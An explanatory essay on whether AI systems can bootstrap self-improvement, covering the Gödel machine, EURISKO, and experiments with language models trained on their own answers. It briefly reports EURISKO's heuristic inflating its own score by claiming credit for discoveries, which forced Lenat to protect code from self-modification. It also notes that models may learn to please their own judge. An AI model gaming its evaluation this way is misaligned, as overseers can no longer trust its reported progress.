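The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that tries to establish which changes are improvements, called the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine runs one program that does its ordinary work alongside another that searches for mathematical proofs. Its designers give it axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, its rewards and costs, and what they know about its environment. They also define its utility as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

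The proof searcher looks for a proof that making one particular rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher. Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent and the utility can be formalized, every such rewrite is optimal in the sense that making it yields more utility than waiting for a better one. The comparison covers the rest of the machine's life, so it includes any effect on later self-improvements. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful change is useful.

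Useful proofs are rarely available. The machine may be able to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, but whether a new way of learning is better depends on the problems the machine will encounter. Success on a thousand test problems would not be a proof, and the axioms may not contain enough information about future problems to allow one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so there may be real improvements that the machine can never prove to be improvements.

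Finding the proofs that do exist is also very slow. Yampolskiy classes Gödel machines with brute-force searches through possible programs, which he considers optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. A proof only 300 bits long, about half a line of text, is one of roughly 10⁹⁰ possible strings, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A Gödel machine could therefore run as designed for billions of years without rewriting itself.

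The Gödel machine is an odd case for the idea of a starting threshold, because its proof searcher needs hardly any intelligence. It can try strings in order and check each one by fixed rules, but this takes an enormous amount of time. Later agents inspired by the Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving that they help.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a counterpart of von Neumann's critical size for language models. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the results to decide what to change. They suggest that below this "introspection threshold", errors build up and progress stalls.

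Their model of such a system is a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the record, and outputs a modified version that does the same. The equation they use to derive it from Kleene's theorem contains a slip. Taken literally, it describes a program that already behaves like its modified version, so the modification would change nothing. They need a program that *prints* its modified version. Kleene's theorem also guarantees such a program, if f(e) is a program that prints the modified version of e.

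They then prove that some finite series of self-modifications leads from a program of this kind to any other program. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that works through all possible texts in order. In the same way, a machine that printed every possible string of letters would eventually print the cure for every disease. The theorem covers bad programs as well as good ones, so it has no bearing on improvement. It does support one of their conclusions about safety. The program can change any rule written into its own code, so a rule that must never change has to be enforced from outside.

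According to another theorem, a finite program that can work out and make *any* change to *any* part of itself, without being given its own code, must contain a description of itself and some means of decoding it. This is plausible, but self-improvement requires far less power than that. A program that can rewrite only its search routine may still improve a great deal. The theorem also excludes random mutation by assumption, and Zhang and colleagues place such blind change in von Neumann's degenerative range. Von Neumann, however, used random changes to the tape to explain how a machine *above* the critical size could produce new forms.

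Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold remains a conjecture, that a system above it might fail to improve, and that Kleene's theorem alone does not show that present language models are below it. For that last claim, they rely on a survey of experiments. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained to predict it, but Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign of such privileged knowledge. Zhang and colleagues add that a model has no established access to its own weights, which are far too numerous to fit into the text it can process at once. They conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

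Even if this is right, it does not connect well with the theorems, because the survey uses "introspection" in a different sense. In the theorems, a program introspects by running its own code for a while and keeping a record, which ordinary software can do by starting a copy of itself. In the survey, introspection means that a model can predict its own answers, recognize its limits and find its mistakes. A model that is very bad at predicting its own answers can still introspect in the theorems' sense by running a copy, giving it a thousand questions and looking at the results.

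### Whether self-knowledge is necessary

Capability can grow a long way without self-knowledge. Evolution led from microbes to people, yet no organism along the way studied its DNA to decide which mutation to try. A self-description that can be copied is therefore very different from self-knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues could reply that evolution is not autonomous, since mutations are blind and the environment does the selecting. Whether selection by the environment counts as outside help depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A population together with its habitat improved itself with little from outside except sunlight, though no single organism did.

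Human engineers do not need complete self-knowledge either. People design computers without knowing how their own neurons produce a design, and AI researchers build better models while understanding only a small part of what the weights in the old ones do. A language model might likewise write a better training program for its successor without reading its own weights. It would need to know a lot about training programs, which depends more on engineering skill than on introspection.

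Self-knowledge should still speed up the search for improvements. Suppose that one in a million possible changes to a program is an improvement, and testing a change takes a minute. A system that tries changes at random will need nearly two years, on average, to find an improvement. If it knows enough about its own weaknesses to narrow the choice to a thousand changes, one of which is an improvement, it will need at most 17 hours. With a month of computing time, the second system would start improving, but the first probably would not. How much self-knowledge a system needs therefore depends on how rare improvements are and how many changes it has time to test, and neither Kleene's theorem nor von Neumann's automaton gives those numbers.

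## Why a level of capability may be too low to start

A system that knows little about itself can still look for improvements by trial and error, but this can fail for several reasons, any one of which can put the system below the starting threshold.

### Four obstacles

The system may not understand its own design well enough to improve it. Someone who knows nothing about engines is unlikely to make a car faster by rearranging the engine's parts, because the parts depend on one another and almost any change stops the car. Trying for longer won't help much unless the person also learns how engines work.

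Even a system that can change itself safely may find good changes so rarely that it gets no signal about where to look. A burglar can open a lock with a ten-digit code in at most 100 tries if it clicks whenever a digit is right. Without the clicks, it can take ten billion tries, because each failure rules out just one code. More computing power or a hint would help in that case. Small language models that fail to improve by training on their own answers, where larger ones succeed, may have a similar problem.

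A system may also find good changes but be unable to tell them from bad ones. A chess player who wins with a new opening may credit the opening even though she won because her opponent blundered. If she judges every change this way, she will pick up bad habits almost as easily as good ones.

An improvement may take more effort than it saves. Suppose a program spends 100 hours finding a change that cuts its running time by 1%. The change saves that much time only after replacing 10,000 hours of use, so if the program will be out of date before then, the search wastes time overall. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an extreme version of this view, which he does not hold. If w units of effort produce an improvement of only log(w), then 1,000 units produce about 6.908. Adding that gain to the original effort raises the improvement to only 6.915, and further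 rounds add almost nothing. He calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

### A small model of judgment

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates how the rarity of good changes and the ability to recognize them work together. A system keeps proposing changes to itself, and a share p of them are good. It accepts a good change with probability s and a bad one with probability f. Each good change it accepts raises its capability by one unit, and each bad one lowers it by one unit. Its expected progress per proposal is

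ps − (1 − p)f

Suppose one proposal in ten is good and the system accepts 80% of the good ones. If it also accepts 5% of the bad ones, it gains 0.08 and loses 0.045 per proposal, for a net gain of 0.035. If it accepts 15% of the bad ones, it loses 0.135, for a net loss of 0.055, and so gets worse instead of better. The threshold is about 8.9%, where the gains and losses cancel out.

In general, the system makes progress only if s/f is greater than (1 − p)/p, where s and f are its chances of accepting a good change and a bad one, and p is the share of proposals that are good. When half of all proposals are good, the system only has to be more likely to accept a good change than a bad one. When one in ten is good, it has to be more than nine times as likely, and when one in a hundred is good, more than 99 times.

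A system that judges changes poorly can sometimes compensate by testing more. Suppose the system that accepts 15% of bad changes now requires each change to pass two independent tests, each as unreliable as its old one. It will accept 64% of the good changes and only 2.25% of the bad ones, and its progress rises to about +0.044. But the second test helps only if it catches bad changes that the first one misses. Testing also takes effort, and if the effort spent on each proposal outweighs the average gain, the system should still do nothing.

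The model treats gains and losses as equal, although a single bug can stop a program altogether (but is at least easy to notice). It also keeps p, s and f fixed. In recursive self-improvement, the changes also affect the system's ability to judge later changes, so its judgment may improve if it starts just above the threshold and worsen if it starts just below, moving it further from the threshold in either case. And p tends to fall as a system uses up the easy improvements, so a system can start above the threshold and later drop below it even if its judgment stays the same.

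### EURISKO

The best-known early program that revised its own methods was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat began at Stanford in 1976. It grew out of his earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to generalize any concept that had few examples. By modifying and combining its concepts, AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes.

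*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), reports that AM began to run out of good ideas after about 200 discoveries and defined such things as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. If those concepts had been changes to AM itself, and AM had accepted 80% of the good ones (s = 0.8) and 15% of the bad ones (f = 0.15), its average gain of 0.44 units per proposal would have become a loss of at least 0.055.

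Lenat thought that AM needed new heuristics for the new subjects it had reached, and that it could discover them the same way it discovered mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown acknowledge in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this proved much harder than Lenat expected. When EURISKO applied its heuristics to each other, the results were almost always useless or worse.

In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat blamed the way he had written the heuristics. AM stored its concepts as short programs in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small edit often turned one sensible mathematical idea into another. The heuristics were much longer, and most edits broke them. Over six years, Lenat divided them into small labeled parts, or "slots", and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of edits then began to produce valuable heuristics.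 In terms of the model, Lenat had raised p by hand. EURISKO later defined new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a game where players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts and a reasonable starting fleet. EURISKO simulated battles for about 1,300 hours of computing time, comparing winning fleets with losing ones and turning the differences into design rules. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns to the 1981 national tournament. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. The organizers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Some of what it had learned still applied, including a rule that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat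 told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the game. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not object because he wanted to win the tournament, but such discoveries would be of little use to a real navy.

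EURISKO won with Lenat's help. He read its results every morning, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won without the other. He wrote that without his weeding, some mistakes would have wasted enormous amounts of time before EURISKO corrected them. This suggests that the program alone would have been far slower, but not necessarily that it would have got worse. Other researchers could not easily check this because Lenat kept the source code private, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The code has since turned up in public archives, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it.

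EURISKO ran into all four obstacles. Lenat designed it to be able to rewrite the code that controlled its own operation, but he reports that this always caused bugs, partly because the program contained too little knowledge about programming. Random changes were also a poor source of improvements. In a simulation of evolution, the animals barely improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations.

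The program also did not reliably evaluate its own heuristics. One new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest possible score, but Lenat could not see what was so good about it. Whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat eventually had to set aside a small section of code that EURISKO could not change.

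Testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because EURISKO might have to use the heuristic to make and test a dozen concepts. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, the program spent roughly a quarter of its time looking for new heuristics and slots. It found 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful slots, or one for every seven hours of searching. None of the heuristics was a powerful new one specific to set theory or number theory.

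Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT, gave another reason why such programs stall. He argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts to find others. AM got from lists to numbers with a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named the resulting lists "numbers". But the heuristic worked by recognizing a few simple kinds of difference between lists, and it could do nothing further with the featureless lists it had made. AM never used it successfully again, and more computing power would not have solved the problem.

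### Hall on the "bootstrap fallacy"

Critics who call unlimited self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy" often cite the programs AM and EURISKO. Hall finds this ironic because these programs came closest to the kind of learning their designers wanted. He agrees that many machines have stopped improving, but asks whether every possible machine must. He calls the level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality".

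Hall distinguishes the ability to build a more intelligent machine from the ability to build an equal. If people built a machine as intelligent as themselves, it could build another just as intelligent, and so on forever, without any of them being able to build a better one. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, has likewise imagined minds that can conceive of a greater mind but cannot make it. If human intelligence fell just short of universality, so would a machine at the human level, and only a superhuman machine could begin improving itself. People would then have to get past the human level without the help of a self-improving machine.

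Some evidence suggests that an intelligence can be too limited to start improving itself. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but Hall is confident that they will never create an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they try. Individual people don't improve themselves exponentially either. They learn quickly as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Inductive bias, the set of assumptions a learner uses to generalize from examples, may also limit self-improvement. Strong assumptions make learning faster but prevent the learner from finding anything that contradicts them, while weak ones make learning too slow for difficult problems.

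Hall answers that a community of scientists can overcome the limits of an individual. A scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may become too set in her ways to accept a new theory. But other scientists make different assumptions, and some of them may find the one that fits. In this way, science replaced people's natural belief in solid, motionless ground with a theory of spinning planets. Hall argues that if engineers can build one machine at the human level, they can build enough of them to form a scientific community. He concludes that self-improvement could proceed without limit only once there was a community of AIs at the level of human research scientists.

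Hall's estimate of where the threshold lies is weak. He suggests that an AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. The figure of 140 comes from a claim about what scientists need, and Hall admits that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. The fact that science has not yet reached a limit also does not establish that it has none, though a self-improving system does not need unlimited potential to start.

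Hall also separates speed from ability. If computers kept improving at their historical rate, a human-level AI would run about 1,000 times faster within a decade and could read a book in a second. This speed would help a system held back by the rarity of good ideas, since it could try many more, but a chimpanzee running 1,000 times faster would probably still not understand computer science.

### How little might be enough

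Yudkowsky considers Good's ultraintelligent machine sufficient to start an intelligence explosion, but far more capable than necessary. The machine only has to be good at building AI, and could be very bad at other things, such as charming people. Evolution produced intelligence without foresight by searching through an enormous number of organisms, 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ on Yudkowsky's naive estimate. Human AI researchers, at the other extreme, think carefully about designs but can try relatively few.

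An AI might succeed somewhere between evolution and a computer scientist. It could be less intelligent than a computer scientist but try many more changes, or try far fewer changes than evolution but choose them better. It could also use each improvement to search for the next, which evolution could not do. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus*, but it did not then use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the mutations that led to modern humans.

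Yudkowsky places improved versions of optimizing compilers and genetic algorithms at the lower end of the range. Genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and selection, have designed good radio antennas but come nowhere near designing a spider's brain. At the upper end, he imagines an AI with John von Neumann's abilities, running very fast and in parallel, that explores computer science more deeply and widely than all previous AI designers. He argues that if this AI could not build something better than itself, neither could people. His best guess is that the threshold lies between the two ends, well below the upper one, but he says this guess rests mostly on ignorance.

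The upper limit is less certain than it looks, because AI researchers learn a great deal from experiments. A mind as capable as von Neumann's but much faster might have a thousand ideas in an afternoon and then wait months for enough computing power to test them.

Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that no system much below the human level can start improving itself with any affordable amount of computing. A mouse trying to redesign mice would presumably do little better than chance. If less capable AIs are in the same position, people will have to keep improving them until they can do computer science about as well as people can, which would put the threshold close to Hall's.

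By 2013, researchers had repeatedly built systems that combined intelligence and search in new ways, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. Writing that year, Yudkowsky used Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that a later system would. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 50 failures, the next attempt has about a 2% chance, while the chance that at least one of the next 50 succeeds is about 50%. But the rule assumes that we know nothing except the number of failures, so after 50 failed perpetual-motion machines it would give the same odds for the next 50.

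### Humanity as a test case

People have greatly raised their own capability without redesigning their brains. Anyone who has learned written arithmetic can multiply two six-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head. Writing also lets each generation start from what the last one knew, and scientific methods help people find their mistakes.

Whether this counts as bootstrapping depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the brain a person is born with, this isn't bootstrapping, because that brain has hardly changed since long before writing. A person who learns arithmetic becomes more capable, but with outside help from teachers and the people who invented the notation. If she grew up alone on an island, she would be very unlikely to invent writing and mathematics in one lifetime.

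If the system is civilization as a whole, then it has raised its own intelligence, since nobody outside it taught people to write or do science. The process was also recursive, because writing and science made further inventions easier.

The accept–reject model helps explain how a group can start when its members cannot. Even if each person rarely has a good idea, a large population will have many. Other people then try the ideas and drop most of those that fail, catching mistakes the inventor missed because their blind spots differ. Imitation also lets millions benefit from one person's hard work. Hall calls human creativity "the tiniest sliver", but thinks it is just enough, together with imitation, to build up knowledge over centuries.

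Besides numbers, a community seems to need members above a certain level of ability, even if that level is too low for any one of them to bootstrap alone. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn a few skills, but nothing comparable has happened to them. Hall concludes that our ancestors crossed some mental threshold after the two lines separated about five million years ago.

An AI at that level might form a community quickly, because engineers can copy it and the copies can share everything they learn. But copies of one model are likely to have the same assumptions and make the same mistakes. Hall's answer to the problem of inductive bias depends on scientists who disagree, so a thousand copies may be much worse at correcting one another than a thousand different people.

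Crossing the threshold does not guarantee rapid progress. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing, about 5,000 years ago.

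## Language models that train on their own output

Small language models sometimes fail to learn from their own answers when larger ones succeed, and this is the most direct experimental evidence for a starting threshold. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage that researchers call pretraining. It can then go through a simple loop:

1. The model writes answers to a set of problems.
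2. Someone or something selects the better answers.
3. Further training makes the model more likely to write answers like those.
4. The improved model tries the problems again.

Training a model on its own output changes its weights, whereas systems such as STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite only the scaffold. The process always relies on outside computers, training software and pretraining text. The experiments differ mainly in where the problems come from and how the better answers are chosen.

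Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) supplied both the problems and the correct answers in *STaR*, an early method for training a language model on its own output. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights), about ten worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained a fresh copy of the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model. The model couldn't learn from problems it always got wrong, so for those they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

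At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, its score rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, close to the 73% of a model 30 times larger trained directly on the answers. Its score on school math problems rose less, from 3.1% to 10.7%.

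The older and smaller GPT-2 could not start the loop even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues mention this in their conclusion without figures, so we cannot tell how close it came. It probably failed because it produced too few correct answers. A model that is right 1% of the time gets about 100 usable answers from 10,000 problems, but one that is never right gets none, even with a perfect answer key.

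Checking answers against a key can also let bad reasoning through. On a question with five choices, a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time, and the loop then trains it on the reasoning that came before the guess, even if it is nonsense. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's answers more random to collect more correct ones, they also got more lucky guesses. In arithmetic, the written steps eventually became meaningless and progress stopped.

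### How well a model can judge its own answers

Without an answer key, the model has to pick out its own best answers, and this can help only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference, the generation–verification gap, as follows:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. When it checks its work, it accepts 32 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it accepts, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would have been zero, and training on the accepted answers would have taught it nothing about which were right.

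The gap is positive whenever the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, even if right answers are rare. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the accept–reject model, because accepting a wrong answer only dilutes the training data, whereas each bad change in that model undoes a good one.

Song and colleagues had models from several families answer each human-written question 128 times and judge every answer. The models judged each answer without the answer key, but the researchers used the keys to find the best cutoffs for accepting an answer, which is a little outside help.

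On math problems, the smallest models had no gap with nearly every method of asking for a judgment, even though they got a fair number of answers right. One well-tuned method did give a Qwen-2 model with half a billion parameters a gap of 3.4 points. Size was not the only factor, since Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, also generally failed.

With some methods, such as asking the model to explain itself and give a score out of ten, more computing in pretraining led to a larger *relative* gap. This is the gap as a share of the possible improvement, or 24 out of 60 points in the example above. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. A better model has fewer mistakes left to remove, and they are harder to spot. The gap shrank when the researchers kept the same judge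 but used a stronger model to write the answers.

Tasks that are easy to check in theory can still be hard for a model to check. Checking a four-by-four sudoku mostly means looking for repeated numbers. Yet when Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters checked their own answers, the ones they accepted were hardly more likely to be right than their answers overall. The 72-billion-parameter model got only 8.8% of the puzzles right, but about 25.8% of the answers it accepted were right. On trivia questions, the difference was less than one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either.

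Song and colleagues also repeated the loop with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate at every size. Greater size helped a model start improving but did not make the improvement last longer. Some of the first round's gain came from the two smaller models partly learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

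### Logic puzzles without an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (June 2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues tested how closely a model that trains on its own output could match one that trains with correct answers. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", for example, she must be lying, so she is a knave and Bob is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

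The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 models puzzles with two or three people, but no solutions. Each model wrote eight answers to a puzzle and judged each one 16 times. If enough judgments agreed, the answer counted as right or wrong; otherwise the researchers dropped it. They trained the model to prefer the answers it had judged right. In a second version, the model criticized and revised its answer for up to four rounds. It learned to prefer a revision it accepted to the answer it had rejected. For comparison, the researchers trained each model with the true solutions. The table gives average accuracy on new puzzles with two to eight people.

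| Size of Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own judgments | Own revisions | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model did even worse than the table suggests. The 8.4% is the best result from four cutoffs for agreement, and the other three left the model less accurate than it was before training. It could learn from true solutions, so the main problem was that it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a sample of 50 of each, it accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

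Poor judgment can also spoil revisions, because a model that rejects a correct answer will try to fix it and may well break it. Qi and colleagues found that the smallest model ruined nearly as many answers as it repaired. When the 4-billion-parameter model revised 100 answers once, it repaired 27 and ruined 12.

The 4-billion-parameter model improved a good deal and then stalled. Its accuracy was 40.7% after one round of training on its own judgments, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. When the second round moved on to puzzles with four or five people, accuracy reached 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when the model trained on true solutions in the same two rounds. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10.3% to about 21% with training on its own judgments and to 28% with training on true solutions.

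With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 from one round with true solutions. Qi and colleagues suggest that models of 12 billion parameters or more may need correct answers less. But the 12-billion-parameter model was the largest they trained, and they used a 27-billion-parameter model only for comparison. We don't know whether a larger model would also come close to the gain from true solutions, or whether the 12-billion-parameter model would stay close over several rounds.

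The results suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles before its judgments do more good than harm. That figure rests on very few models, and no Gemma model tested scored between 7.8% and 31%. Size doesn't reliably predict whether a model will benefit either. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% using its own judgments, compared with 30.6% when it had the true solutions.

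Training on more open-ended problems, such as proofs and science questions, also gave weaker results. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma gained only 1.6 points on one standard math test and 2.9 on another. Increasing the training data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of its own answers helped little, and made the model slightly worse on two tests.

### Small models that did improve

Other experiments in 2025 improved models about as small as those that had failed. One of these, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), had a model invent its own programming problems. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, the input from the program and output, or the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

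Separate software runs Python code to check that each problem works and that the answer is right. The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for setting them. The reward for setting a problem is 0.75 if the model solves it a quarter of the time, and zero if the model always or never solves it, so the model learns to set problems that are hard but possible.

Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. Zhao and colleagues say the method uses "zero data", meaning that people supplied no problems or answers for this stage. But the model had already learned from a great deal of human-written code, and it relied on Python to check its work, help that the smallest Gemma model did not have.

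A reliable check lowers the starting threshold because the model no longer needs good judgment of its own. But such a check doesn't explain every case in which a small model improved. Qi and colleagues note that R-Zero and two other methods from 2025 improved models with as few as 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. One of these methods, INTUITOR, has no outside check and rewards the model for being confident in its answers. Qi and colleagues conclude that success may depend heavily on the subject and the model family.

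Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found one reason why model families differ. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game initially and received the same training, which rewarded correct solutions. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

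Qwen already tended to check its work and try something else when an approach failed. It also set itself smaller goals or worked backward from the target more often than Llama, which rarely did any of these things. Training of this kind can only reinforce what a model already does in some of its successful attempts, so it had little to reinforce in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of these habits from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, while examples filled with meaningless text of the same length had no effect. Llama had needed the habits, and a little outside help in acquiring them let it learn much more from its own later attempts. However, the experiment covers only one game, and Llama improved somewhat even without the extra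 training, so the results are better evidence of why improvement stalls than of why it fails to start.

More recent systems also differ in what they take from outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for information. The model writes both the questions and the answers, but the search system and the documents it finds are external. *J-Zero* (August 2026) combines the roles of challenger, solver and judge, again without human-written training data.

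### Model collapse

All these methods select among a model's answers in some way. If each new model trains on the previous one's output without selection, the models will probably collapse, gradually losing variety and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Ilia Shumailov and others in which this happened, an effect known as model collapse.

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words that a model writes, and the model's successor learns from a sample of 1,000 of those words. The sample has about a 37% chance of missing the word. If it does, a successor that copies the sample exactly will never use the word, and neither will any later generation. Other rare words, facts and ways of solving problems can disappear in the same way.

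Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate the loss of diversity in a simple case, where diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation copies a sample of N outputs from the last, diversity falls on average by 1/N of its value per generation. With samples of 100, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

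Collapse can be avoided by keeping or adding real data. In the simplest model,

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where P is the distribution of real data, Qₜ is that of the model's output in generation t, and αₜ is the share of real data in the next training set. Each round multiplies the difference between the model and the real data by 1 − αₜ. With 10% real data every time, less than a tenth of the original difference remains after 22 rounds.

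The share of real data can even shrink toward zero if the shares add up to infinity over time. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually eliminate the difference, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it forever. This calculation ignores random sampling losses, so the samples also have to grow fast enough to make those losses negligible.

Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and others that even a tiny share of AI-generated text can cause collapse, meaning that more training data stops helping. Zenil and colleagues review other studies in which keeping the old data or correcting the new data prevented the damage. These results can all be true because they concern different training methods.

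Selecting the better answers gives some protection, but it can also reduce variety. When Song and colleagues ran repeated loops, the models became more likely to answer a question correctly on one try but less likely to answer it correctly at least once in many tries. The models may have been rejecting correct answers that they rarely gave and settling on wrong ones.

### Whether imitation can be improvement

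In January 2026 Zenil argued that a model training on its own output cannot lead to an intelligence explosion. The later version, written with Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, withdraws some claims that were too strong, including one that the share of real data must never approach zero. Its central argument is still that nothing makes a model better if it only imitates itself.

The mathematics is simple. Suppose a new model R trains on the output of an old model Q. Its average error in predicting that output is

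H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. Training can reduce only the second term, which is zero when R and Q are the same. If the old model gets 40% of its answers right, a perfect imitation will also get 40% right. An imperfect one may do better or worse, but only by accident.

One objection is that successful systems do more than imitate. The rules of chess determined who won when AlphaZero played itself, and a proof checker can check a model's proofs just as a Python interpreter can test its code. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and say it doesn't matter whether people are involved, as long as something other than the model can show when the model is wrong.

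A model that judges its own answers falls between these cases, because it has no outside check but does more than imitate. In the earlier example, the model that got 40% of its answers right could select a set in which 64% were right, and training on that set would improve it. The argument about imitation therefore doesn't rule out this kind of self-improvement. In practice, mistakes in the model's judgment limit the improvement, and the model may learn to give answers it rates highly rather than correct ones.

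The judgment itself can improve, at least for a while. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones. After one round, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the model got better at a skill it needed for the next round, but its gains still shrank quickly. The sample came from the puzzles used for training, so its judgment may have improved less on unfamiliar puzzles.

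### New abilities or old ones

Many researchers suspect that these methods mostly make a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Qi and colleagues tested this by having the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model try each puzzle 32 times. Three rounds of training raised its accuracy on a single try from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. They concluded that training had mainly "sharpened" existing abilities.

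The puzzles are not ideal for this test because the small ones are easy to solve by luck. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one almost 99% of the time. The model may therefore have learned to solve such puzzles by reasoning even though its score for 32 tries didn't change. On a standard math test, where guessing is harder, the score for 32 tries also stayed almost the same, but it was already 93.8% and had little room to rise.

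There is also some evidence for new abilities. Without hints, GPT-J learned addition in stages. It was generally poor at sums of a given length until it could reliably do sums one digit shorter. It then began to get some of the longer sums right, which gave it new material to learn from. In a further experiment that added longer sums to the training, it solved many with nine or ten digits, lengths it had never seen in training. However, it had an answer key throughout. Mingjie Liu and colleagues claimed in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training extends what models can reason about, while Fang Wu and colleagues argued in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that even then a model may not get beyond what it could do at the start.

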